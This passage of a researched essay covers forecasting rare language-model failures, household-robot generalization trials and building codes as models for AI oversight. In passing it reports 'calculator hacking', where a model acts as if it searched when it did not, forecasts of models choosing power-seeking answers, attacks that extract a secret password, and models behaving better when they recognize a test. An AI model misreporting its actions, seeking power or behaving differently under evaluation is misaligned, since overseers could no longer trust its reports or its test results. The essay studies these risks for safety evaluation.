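It can also do so long before the billion miles have been driven. After 10 million miles, each car has met about ten surprises, nearly all different, so the two cases look alike. After 100 million miles, each has met about a hundred. Only about 37 of the first car's surprises have happened just once, compared with practically all of the second car's. By then the second maker has good reason to stop relying on fixes for individual faults.

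The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of failure. Filing every fall under "stairs" leaves few one-offs, but an engineer who also records the shape of the stairs, the clutter and the lighting will see many. It makes sense to group failures that a single fix would remove, though the maker may not know which those are until it has tried the fix. The estimate also assumes that future use resembles the trial, and it gives every failure equal weight, although the unseen kinds may be the worst. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* imagines a fire insurer that prevents 95% of fires by learning from each one, but still faces ruin from the rare giant fires it has never seen. An insurer's losses do have a ceiling, as readers objected, but it can be high enough to bankrupt the insurer.

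### Forecasting from near misses

The Good–Turing estimate relies on counting observed failures, but a tester may have seen none of the most serious kinds. With language models, a tester can also gather evidence by giving a model the same query thousands of times and measuring how close it comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used these measurements to forecast failures among far more queries than had been tested.

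The *elicitation probability* of a query, written p, is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query might produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. A single test would almost certainly record it as safe, but its p of one in 10,000 makes it riskier than a query with a p of one in a billion. Testers can estimate p by sampling many responses. For one specific response, they can compute the probability directly from the model's predictions for each word.

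The next step is to look only at the highest values, since a few queries usually account for most of the risk. The highest p in a set of 1,000 queries shows roughly how risky the worst query in a thousand is, but the forecaster wants to know how risky the worst one is in 100,000 or more.

To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line in the tail, once the forecaster takes its logarithm:

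log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. This also gives a straight line on a plot of −log p against the number of queries, with logarithmic scales on both axes.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of one in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in 1,000. In natural logarithms, −log p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of 25%. If each further tenfold increase in queries lowers −log p by another 25%, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a p of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%. A model that never failed during the test would then fail about one time in 50 on that last query.

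The forecaster can also combine the values of p to estimate the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to fail. If p is one in a million for each of a million queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had another model write up to 100,000 queries on each topic. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries, then measured the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For harmful requests, the forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

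A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts were off by much more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those outside the margin were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The longest extrapolations spanned about three orders of magnitude, whereas a deployed model may receive billions of queries.

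Another experiment comes closer to the problem of varied environments. Companies adapt a model to different jobs with a *system prompt*, a standing set of instructions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as a bid for more power. They forecast how probable the bad answer would be under the system prompt most likely to produce it, with an average error of five percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a maker most needs a forecast. A multiple-choice answer is also weak evidence of what an agent would do with access to someone's email.

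### When the test queries differ from real ones

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest building the test set from past usage or a small beta test, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people use new models in new ways. For two months, OpenAI offered Dots only to subscribers on its $100 plan. That period could have supplied queries for such a test set, though from unusually keen users.

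Later work found that the assumption can fail even when both sets come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

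Their explanation is close to Koopman's second case. Real prompts come in many kinds, and a risky kind may be too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in use. The line then describes only the kinds the tester happened to sample. In another of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. Jones and colleagues' forecasts may have done better because they had another model write the queries on each topic from a single instruction, which probably made those queries more alike than the prompts of real users.

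Schwarzer and Niekum also drew the test set only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment set from the others, which more than quadrupled the squared error. Their remedy, training the model until its worst failures fall on the line, cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But the training can correct for a shift in the queries only if it uses samples from the real deployment.

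In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that harmless rewording can change a query's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. A test set that covers the right topics in the wrong words could therefore miss the riskiest queries. The researchers also reduced the number of samples needed to measure these probabilities by a factor of 10 to 20, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails more often, and correcting for the difference. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to measure individual probabilities precisely, which could feed into the forecasts. Better measurements make the points on the plot more accurate, but they can't account for kinds of queries that the tester never collected.

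The best evidence on past usage comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, and measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they compared these rates with the new model's rates in real conversations. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted 1.7.

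Most of that error came from differences between the test setup and the live system. The researchers estimated that with a perfect setup, changes in what users asked would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error. For ordinary chat, one season's conversations are therefore a reasonable guide to the next season's. The evidence is weaker for agents because the ChatGPT study excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. An agent's behavior also depends on the state of the accounts it can reach, which testers may not be able to reconstruct exactly.

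Basing tests on past usage doesn't solve the problem of rare failures either. As Williams and colleagues note, a million simulated conversations will probably not include a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same limitation. A maker could use past conversations as the test set for a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. These conversations would cover ordinary changes in use better than invented queries do, but could still leave out rare kinds of conversation.

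### Whether better models shrink the tail

Koopman's arithmetic treats each kind of surprise as a separate fault with its own fix, but people don't learn to drive that way. Liu and Feng point out that people typically need less than a hundred hours of practice, and then cope with most of the odd things they meet. A model with enough general understanding might do the same. It could work out from the worker's vest and the loose pole that the stop sign is temporary, without having seen that scene before. One improvement would then remove thousands of kinds of failure, because the 100,000 kinds would come from a much smaller number of gaps in understanding. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argued similarly that a system good at generalizing would handle the long tail well, or would at least learn as it encountered new cases.

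Koopman is skeptical, arguing that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations and that robotaxis rely on remote human helpers because their makers could not train for every case. The essay's author raised a different difficulty in reply to the commenter, that a model may predict the world very well without reliably doing what people want. An agent could understand invoices perfectly and still pay one that its user would have wanted to check.

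New models can also bring new failures. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 had similar rates of many of the kinds of misbehavior that Williams and colleagues tracked, but those kinds were already known, so the similar rates are poor evidence about how either model handles novelty.

A better test would keep some kinds of failure out of training. If a new model improves on them about as much as on the familiar kinds, it has become better at handling novelty. If it improves only on the familiar kinds, its maker has been fixing known failures one by one. The maker would have to keep the held-out kinds secret from its own engineers, who would otherwise be tempted to fix them.

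The maker could also track how often new kinds of failure occur per mile or per task in each version, in comparable environments and with the same effort to detect them. This needs far less driving than comparing death rates. If new kinds of failure occur once every million miles and a new model halves that rate, about 20 million miles would give an 80% chance of detecting the change, provided the old rate is well known. The comparison should start before the maker patches the new model's first failures, because later results would mix the model's general ability with the effect of the patches.

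## Trials in unfamiliar homes and simulated settings

To test how a robot copes with unfamiliar homes, its maker can train it in one set of homes and measure how much worse it does in others. Physical Intelligence published a trial of this kind in April 2025, and Figure published a larger one in September 2026. Both companies mainly measured whether the robot finished its chores, which is only part of what a buyer needs to know.

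### The same amount of data from more homes

Physical Intelligence tested its household model, π0.5, in three real homes that were absent from the training data. The model controlled two-armed wheeled robots, which received short commands such as "place the dishes in the sink" and attempted each task ten times in each home. The score was roughly the share of steps completed. With four dishes to move, for example, the robot earned a point for each dish it picked up and another for each it put in the sink. The company reported consistent success on a variety of tasks in all three homes.

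A good score in a new home might come from the variety of homes in the training data or simply from the amount of data. To separate the two, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations but gave every version the same number of unique samples, so the 104-location version had about a thirty-fifth as much data per location as the three-location version. They tested each version on four chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and since the amount of data was constant, the variety must have helped. The results probably understate the effect of variety, because every version had already been trained on data from lighter, stationary robot arms that the company had placed in many other homes.

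The most informative comparison was with a control version that the researchers trained on data from the test rooms. The 104-location version performed about as well, so with that many training locations, unfamiliarity with the rooms was no longer a major cause of failure.

"About as well" is imprecise, though, because the standard comparison used about 40 trials per version. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across trials, and the trials are independent, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about ±13 points. A ten-point advantage for the version that knew the rooms could easily have gone unnoticed.

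The match also depended on data from outside these homes. In the first phase of training the full model, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household chores, such as laboratory robots and captioned images from the web. Versions that skipped this broader training did significantly worse, including one trained on data from the test rooms. Training on data from more homes also helped the robot pick out kinds of objects missing from its training, such as a pill bottle or a grill lighter, though it improved more slowly on these than on familiar kinds.

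*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Each "environment" consisted of one object and one background, far less than a home. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations in each, so more environments also meant more data. With robot data alone, average success across six tasks in unfamiliar environments was 12% after training in three environments, 32.5% after five and 53.6% after ten. Adding 28 hours of video of people cooking raised these figures to 41.7%, 53.6% and 66.1%. Training in five environments with the videos therefore matched training in ten without them.

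The 145 hours of laboratory recordings helped much less than the 28 hours of cooking video. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the variety of scenes matters more than the amount of video. That fits the π0.5 result, but the two sets of video also differed in how naturally people moved, so this comparison isolates the effect of variety less cleanly than the π0.5 result does.

### Thirty rented homes

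Figure first trained its model, Helix 2.5, on Index, a large collection of recordings of people doing everyday tasks. It then trained the model on three chores and tested it in the 30 rented homes described earlier. 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's announcement, gives the most detailed breakdown of the results, along with results for an otherwise identical model that was not trained on Index.

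| Chore | Requirement for success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the head, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

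Figure's text gives the last percentage as 9%, but the counts in its chart work out to 8.3%. News reports accordingly differ, with 爱范儿 giving 9% and IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) giving 8%.

This scoring is much stricter than Physical Intelligence's. If each toy is an independent attempt, a robot that clears all 14 toys 40% of the time must succeed with about 94% of individual toys, which would be its score under a rule that gave credit for each toy. By the same reasoning, it succeeds with about 89% of individual towels, so the living room may have the lowest score only because it has the most objects. The two headline results therefore don't show whether π0.5 is the better robot.

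Figure called its result "zero-shot", meaning that the robots had no training in these homes or with these objects. They had already learned all three chores elsewhere, and Figure used a separate fixed version of the model for each chore. Figure obtained toys, towels and bedding for the trial and checked that none of them appeared in the data for those chores, first with an AI model and then by hand. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces belonged to the homes. The trial therefore included unfamiliar rooms and towels, but not the unusual things that a particular family might own.

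The version of the model with Index succeeded nearly seven times as often as the version without it in the same homes, and the 48-point gap is far larger than any plausible margin of error. Because the homes and objects were new, this result contradicts the claim, which 极客公园 reported from others in the industry, that the model doesn't generalize at all. But all three chores were familiar, so the trial doesn't show whether the robot can do a new one.

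The comparison also does not show which feature of Index helped, because Index added a great deal of both data and variety, whereas the π0.5 experiment changed only the variety. Comparing Helix 2.5 with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, has the same weakness. According to 爱范儿, Helix 02 needed data from the place where it would work, and Helix 2.5 matched its success rate at a single site with half as much adaptation data. This resembles Physical Intelligence's control, but the two Helix models differ in other ways. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model, while Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned from Index alone before its training on the chores.

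Figure's chart divides the successes by chore, but a buyer would learn more from a division by home. Suppose the robots made 14 attempts in each home. The 237 successes, with at least one in every home, could then be spread evenly, with seven or eight in each, so that every buyer gets a robot that finishes about half its chores. Or there could be a perfect 14 in fifteen homes, 13 in one, and a single success in each of the other fourteen, so that about half the buyers get an excellent robot and the rest get one that nearly always fails. The truth probably lies between these extremes, but we can't tell where from the average. Salvador judged that the trial showed progress but left a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable housework, which seems right in either case.

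### Simulated kitchens

A company can test in far more simulated homes than it could rent. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,500 simulated kitchens for training robots and another ten for testing them. The researchers took 50 floor plans from homes for sale across the United States on Zillow and reproduced each plan as closely as they could. They also designed 50 styles, each a selection of fixtures, appliances and surface textures. Combining every plan with every style produced the 2,500 training kitchens. The ten test kitchens use other plans and styles.

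The benchmark has 365 tasks. Of these, 65 need a single skill, such as opening a drawer or turning a knob, and the other 300 combine several. For the longer tasks, the researchers used a language model to list kitchen activities and describe tasks within each, then wrote the code themselves. In their first experiment, they trained four robot models on 300 tasks and measured how often each completed 50 selected tasks. The best model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, averaged 20%. π0.5 averaged 16.9%, with 39.6% on single-skill tasks, 7.1% on longer tasks it had trained on, and 1.2% on longer tasks it hadn't. The tests used the training kitchens, so the results show how well the models handled unfamiliar tasks but provide little evidence about their performance in unfamiliar places.

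The figure of 2,500 can mislead in the same way as the number of trials in one home. If a failure depends only on the floor plan, the 50 kitchens with the same plan repeat one test. If a robot passed in all 2,500, the upper bound on the share of floor plans that cause such failures would be 5.8%, the figure for 50 independent plans, rather than 0.12%. Combining each plan with each style does expose failures that depend on both, such as those caused by a narrow gap beside a fridge whose door opens the wrong way. But it covers only combinations of the features that somebody thought to vary. For example, a replica that matches the floor plan of a house for sale will not contain the shopping bags the owner leaves in front of the oven.

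Simulation is useful for training. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a low-level controller that learned in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with randomly varied conditions, then worked directly on real robots. Using simulation to predict a success rate is harder. π0.5 scored 16.9% in simulated kitchens and succeeded consistently in three real homes, but the robot, tasks, training and scoring all differed, so neither result can be converted into the other. Physical Intelligence compared its mock rooms with the three real homes and found performance in the mock rooms representative. That finding doesn't extend to simulated rooms, because the mock rooms have real drawers and real friction.

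A maker can measure a simulator's error by running the same tests in both worlds. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, the 2025 paper cited earlier for its definition of performance, takes this approach. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

(average over all simulated scenes) + (average of real minus simulated results in the paired scenes)

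Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of 2,500 simulated kitchens. Its maker then tests it in 40 real kitchens, where it succeeds in 60%, and in simulated replicas of those 40, where it succeeds in 75%. The simulator overstates the success rate by 15 points, so subtracting 15 points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 55%. This is lower than the 60% from the real kitchens alone because the robot did better in the replicas than in the 2,500 simulated kitchens, which suggests that those 40 kitchens were a little easier than average.

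How much the correction helps depends on r, the correlation between real and simulated results in the same kitchen. If both results have the same variance and the simulated scenes are very numerous, the variance of the corrected estimate is 2(1 − r) times that of an estimate from the real tests alone. At r = 0.8, the factor is 0.4, so 40 paired kitchens are as informative as 100 real kitchens without a simulator. At r = 0.3, the factor is 1.4, and the maker would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. A weighted version of the formula, which gives a poor simulator less influence, avoids that loss. Neither version helps much with rare harms. If an injury occurs in one kitchen in 10,000, the 40 real tests will almost certainly include no injuries to check the simulator against.

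Testers can also generate environments for software agents by combining different user histories, connected tools and settings. Jones and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 system prompts varied only the instructions, so it did not include users who change their minds halfway through a task or a payment made from an account the agent can't see.

### A finished chore can still be a dangerous one

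None of the scores above measures safety. A robot can fail by taking too long over a towel, which does little harm, and can succeed at putting toys in a basket even if it knocks a lamp off a table along the way. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026) describes a Figure demonstration in which a robot fails to grasp the last object in a living room and tries again from another angle. Retrying is useful when the object is a toy, but it could break a wine glass or hurt a cat.

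The trials recorded very little that would separate these cases:

| Trial | What counted | Information about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, π0.5 | Share of steps completed | No points lost for contact or damage |
| 박정환 on Figure, Helix 2.5 | Whole chore completed | A safety intervention counted as a failure |
| Nasiriany and colleagues, first experiment | Whole task completed | None in the success rates |
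| Li and colleagues | Task completed | Some failures sorted by how far the robot missed |

Physical Intelligence's robots followed the model's target positions without separate collision detection. That makes collisions more likely and a record of them more useful, but a robot that chipped a plate on the way to the sink would have earned the same points as one that didn't. In some evaluations, testers also cancelled attempts because of robot failures, time limits or other causes, and the company removed these attempts from the results. If testers had cancelled four of 40 attempts and the other 36 averaged 85%, counting the cancelled ones as zero would lower the score to about 77%. Removing them is reasonable when comparing two models, if breakdowns have nothing to do with the model, but a buyer would want them included.

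Figure's rule was better for this purpose. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. But the published totals combine these interventions with every other kind of failure, so anywhere from none to all of the 183 failures could have involved one. At a rate of ten interventions in 420 attempts, a household that asks for three chores a day would need an intervention about every two weeks. Even with none in 420 attempts, the rule of three means the true rate could be as high as one in 140, or about one every seven weeks, assuming the attempts were independent.

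Even a separate count of interventions would miss some dangers. A supervisor steps in after noticing a problem, so the count would leave out a hand that swings past a shelf of glasses and happens to miss. Outsiders can look for such moments in the four hours of video that Adcock posted from the homes. But if the attempts averaged three minutes, all 420 would have taken 21 hours, so the video would show at most about a fifth of them.

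Li and colleagues' sorting of failures comes closer to a record of near misses. They separated cases in which the robot never got near the object from those in which it missed by a few centimeters. On five of the six tasks, all the failures they examined for the model without human video were of the second kind. This was good news for their research, since the robot had almost succeeded. For safety, though, a near miss could be worse than never reaching the object, because a robot that misses a kettle's handle by three centimeters may tip the kettle over.

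More useful records would take little extra work to produce. A physics simulator already calculates the contacts between the robot and its surroundings, so a tester would only have to save the forces and note what the robot touched. Simulation can also test how the robot behaves near a toddler on the stairs, which would be too dangerous to try with a real child in a rented house. In real homes, the robot could log unexpected resistance in its joints, and testers could photograph each room before and after. The maker could then report separately how often the robot finished, how often it touched something it shouldn't have, and how often a person had to step in.

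### Whether wider training replaces local checks

Supporters of general models conclude from these results that a robot trained in enough different homes doesn't need to be validated in each new one. The evidence supports part of this conclusion. Physical Intelligence's control suggests that, with enough variety in the training homes, collecting more training data in the buyer's home adds little to average performance. Figure's experience with the two Helix models suggests the same. Makers save a lot by skipping this step, and a household robot could hardly become a mass product if they had to collect data in every buyer's home.

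Validating the robot in the home is a separate step, meant to find out whether this home is one of the bad ones. Its value depends on how common bad homes are. Suppose a check costs $200 and always detects a bad home, where the robot would cause $20,000 of damage. If one home in ten is bad, each check prevents an average of $2,000 of damage and is well worth the money. If only one in a thousand is, it prevents $20 and the maker should skip it. The check breaks even at one in a hundred, and wider training can push the share of bad homes below that, so the supporters' argument is sound in principle.

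The maker still has to show that the share of bad homes is low enough, and it can't use training homes to do so, because the robot has already learned from them. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one home in a hundred is bad, the maker must test about 300 randomly chosen homes, ten times as many as Figure rented, and find no bad ones. The variety of training data is growing much faster than the variety of tests. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people upload 30 minutes of video to the collection every second, and each 1,000 hours contains 116 unique environments. If that ratio held as the collection grew, Index would gain about 5,000 environments a day.

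A local check can also become much smaller as the model improves. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.5 persistently struggles with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that are physically hard to open. A robot that can't work a particular handle will fail on it every time, so a buyer could find the problem in ten minutes by having the robot open every drawer in the house. That test would probably not show how the robot behaves on the stairs when the children come home and take off their shoes there.

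## Building codes and site inspections

Almost every building is different, and nobody can create a hurricane to test a finished house, so building departments check the parts, the design and the workmanship separately. They also send an inspector to the site while mistakes are still visible. Their rules usually start as *model codes*, which private bodies write and governments adopt with changes. A maker of household robots could use much of this method, though one important part of it is missing for AI.

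### One house, from parts to alterations

Suppose a family builds a two-story house with a winding staircase. Many of the parts, such as the smoke alarms and the electrical panel, are *listed*, meaning that an independent laboratory has tested samples, lets the maker print the laboratory's mark on the product, and periodically visits the factory to check that production still matches the samples. The inspector at the house looks for the mark and checks that the electrician followed the installation instructions, but doesn't repeat the laboratory's tests.

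The architect designs the house to follow the building code. For example, the International Residential Code, the model for most American rules for houses, requires each winding step in a staircase to be at least 6 inches deep at its narrow end. A plan reviewer compares the drawings with the code, and the building department issues a permit once the architect has corrected any errors.

Inspections follow the order of construction, because each stage hides the one before. An inspector looks at the trenches and reinforcing steel before the builder pours the foundation, and at the frame, pipes and wiring before plasterboard covers them. After a final inspection, the building department issues a certificate of occupancy and a family moves in. If the family later wants to remove a load-bearing wall, it needs another permit and more inspections, but it can repaint the bedrooms without either.

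Stricter codes mostly apply to new construction. Florida, for example, doesn't make owners of older homes bring them up to the latest code (The Journalist's Resource, *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*). An old house with steps that taper almost to nothing, like the one where the robot fell, can legally stand next to a new one.

The building department never tests how the whole house behaves. It doesn't need to, because engineers know how the parts combine. The roof's weight passes to the walls and then to the foundation, and an engineer can calculate the loads on paper. Nobody can do that calculation for a robot's learned behavior, so testing the robot separately on clutter and on winding stairs didn't predict its fall. AI developers who borrow from building codes will need to test combinations of conditions instead.

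### Rules about construction and rules about results

The 6-inch step is a *prescriptive rule*, which specifies how to build something. Anyone with a tape measure can check it. A *performance rule* specifies a result, such as a roof that stays on in winds of a stated speed. The designer chooses the method but must supply calculations or test results as evidence. Performance rules allow new materials and unusual designs, but the reviewer must be able to tell good evidence from bad.

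A code for household robots would need both performance rules and prescriptive rules. Nobody knows which weights a neural network should have, so rules about the robot's behavior have to specify results. One rule might require the robot to stop safely when an obstacle leaves it too little room to step, with trials on a range of staircases as evidence. Rules about the home can be prescriptive because staircases are easy to measure. For example, the maker might allow its robot only on stairs where every step is at least 8 inches deep along the robot's path.

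That wording is inadequate because the family's shoes pushed the robot off its usual path and onto the narrow side of the steps. A safe prescriptive rule would have to cover the full width of every step, which would exclude the new house too, because its winding steps may legally be only 6 inches deep at the narrow end. A performance rule would let a better robot use those stairs if its maker could prove that it can use them safely.

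### Hurricane damage in Florida

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in Florida in 1992, when building codes varied by locality. The International Code Council cites an estimate that poor code enforcement in Miami-Dade County accounted for $4 billion of the insured losses, though the council writes the main American model codes and so has an interest in the finding. Florida adopted a single, much stricter statewide code in 2001.

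*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) compares insured losses for homes built before and after the new code to find out whether it reduced damage. According to The Journalist's Resource, which described a working-paper version, the data covered about one in eight Florida homes and included 593,663 claims worth over $8 billion from 2001 to 2010. The researchers also had data on wind speed and duration in 18 tropical cyclones, which helped them separate the code's effect from the weather's.

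*Building for Disaster*, published in The Regulatory Review, reports that homes built to the code suffered 53% less damage. Their owners were also less likely to file a claim, and counting both effects, the reduction was 72%. The two figures are consistent if these owners filed about 40% fewer claims and each claim was 53% smaller, since 0.6 × 0.47 is about 0.28.

The working paper estimated that complying adds $3,254 to the cost of an average new home. The published paper estimates that each dollar of added cost saves $6 in losses and that the code pays for itself in about eight years. Earlier estimates from the same project range from $2.37 to $7.93 saved per dollar, depending on the data and assumptions. The return also varies by location. Under the team's most pessimistic assumptions, the code does not pay for itself in the parts of Florida where homes need protection from windborne debris.

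Homes built after 2001 also had newer roofs, which may explain some of the difference, and it's hard to separate the effect of age from that of the code completely. Construction had also started to improve before 2001. NAHB, the home builders' association, examined 1,100 Florida homes and found significantly less damage in those built after 1994, the year of the first new code after Andrew. Because Simmons and colleagues grouped homes from the late 1990s with older ones, they may have understated the benefit of stricter building standards. Their data also covered property losses rather than injuries. Verisk's *Florida's Investment in Building Codes Pays Off* notes that the decade brought many hurricanes but none as strong as Andrew.

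A companion study, *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017), bears more directly on inspection. It used ratings of how well each local department adopted and enforced its codes, and found that good local enforcement reduced losses by a further 15–25%. The content of the code therefore seems to matter more than the diligence of the inspectors. But every department in the comparison enforced its code to some degree, so the study can't show how many builders would follow a code that nobody checked.

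A Florida Senate meeting packet reports that 455 surveyed homes built to the modern code had no structural damage from Hurricane Ian. If the homes were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of structural damage below 0.7%. But they all went through the same storm, so they amount to far fewer than 455 independent tests.

### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, fire spread up the new cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The tower's recent refurbishment had official approval. The public inquiry blamed decades of government failure, a slapdash construction culture and dishonest manufacturers, according to Building's *Construction's day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*.

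The trouble began with product testing. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Their maker, Arconic, had test results showing that the panels performed far worse when folded into box-shaped cassettes, as on the tower, than when riveted flat. The certificate that British designers relied on did not distinguish between the two. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had passed a large fire test with extra fire-resistant boards in the wall, but its marketing did not mention the boards. Classification was also weak, because official guidance relied on "Class 0", a rating based on small tests of a panel's surface that revealed little about how the plastic inside would burn.

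The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* concludes that building control approval should have ensured that errors in the design or materials were found and corrected before work started, but didn't. The local council still issued a completion certificate in 2016.

A system of staged checks is much weaker when every stage relies on the same certificate. Four independent checks that each miss a fault one time in five would together miss it one time in 625. If all four rely on the same misleading certificate, they miss the fault every time. An AI model that recognizes a test and behaves better during it could make its own certificate misleading, even if nobody at the company intended it.

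The Florida result is an average over a great many homes, so it is consistent with Grenfell and is weak evidence about rare disasters. Florida's code also has the unusual advantage that hurricanes test it every few years, and insurance claims soon reveal its weaknesses. A code for AI agents would get similar feedback about common mistakes such as double payments, but could be wrong about rare and serious ones for a long time.

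The inquiry also proposed a single regulator for an industry whose oversight had been divided, Building magazine reported. The same reasoning applies to household robots. A robot may combine one company's model with another's body and a third's app, and each company could reasonably assume that another had checked whether the robot could handle stairs.

### A building code for software

Carl Landwehr, a computer security researcher, compared software to buildings in a 2013 talk, *Metaphorical Cybersecurity and Building Codes*, and developed the comparison in an opinion article for Communications of the ACM, *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*. He argued that security staff are like firefighters in a medieval city, kept busy because the industry keeps building firetraps. He wanted software developers to agree on their own building code without waiting for legislation, as the building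 trades had done.

Landwehr's main practical point was that inspections must stay simple. The security flaws that attackers exploit most often are ordinary programming errors. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, came from a missing check on the size of a block of memory. Automated tools can find many errors of this kind, and some programming languages prevent them. Landwehr would have left out of the building code any requirement that only an expert reviewer could judge, because there would never be enough reviewers. He expected the building code to need waivers and regular updates, and did not expect it to stop a determined attacker.

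Landwehr then reported in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda* (2015) on a workshop that set out to draft such a code for medical device software. That code, like the article's, covered security and the program itself, which is the same in every copy. It would not have helped the twelve-bed clinic, where the deterioration alert calculated its score correctly from readings that were hours old. The clinic needed a rule about the site, such as a maximum delay between taking a reading and entering it.

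Learned behavior also makes simple inspection harder. An automated tool can look for a missing memory check, but it can't scan a neural network for a habit of stepping to the narrow side of a staircase. Much of the software around the network is still easy to inspect. For instance, a tool could confirm that an alert displays the age of the reading it used, or that an agent can't spend more than its stated limit.

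Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, looked for lessons for AI in five other fields, including green building standards. They recommend that US government agencies set up processes for retesting AI systems as they change, much as a building department inspects alterations. Participants in the workshops behind their report also heard that a new American workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years to write. Personal agents have spread much faster, so a code for them would need a quicker way to add rules, perhaps through temporary rules that expire unless renewed.

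### What robot standards ask of the home

The main international safety standard for household robots is ISO 13482, published as ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It covers robots that do chores, help people move, or carry people around. Makers must identify hazards, reduce the risks and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must consider "unexpected travel surfaces and environmental conditions", people jumping into the robot's way, and wrong decisions by the robot. The standard also covers limits on where a robot operates, which makers can set with floor markers or in software.

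All of these duties fall on the manufacturer and the supplier. The ISO standard treats the home as a source of hazards that the manufacturer should foresee, and it assumes that somebody has installed the robot properly. It is closer to the rules for listing an appliance than to a building code, because it doesn't make a householder or an inspector responsible for confirming that a particular staircase is suitable.

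A second edition had reached final approval by May 2026, twelve years after the first. The draft, *Robotics*, extends the standard to service robots in commercial use. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticized the draft for lacking binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for the hazards that arise when people and robots react to each other. China approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots in October 2026 to settle what such robots must be able to do and how to make them safe, according to 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026).

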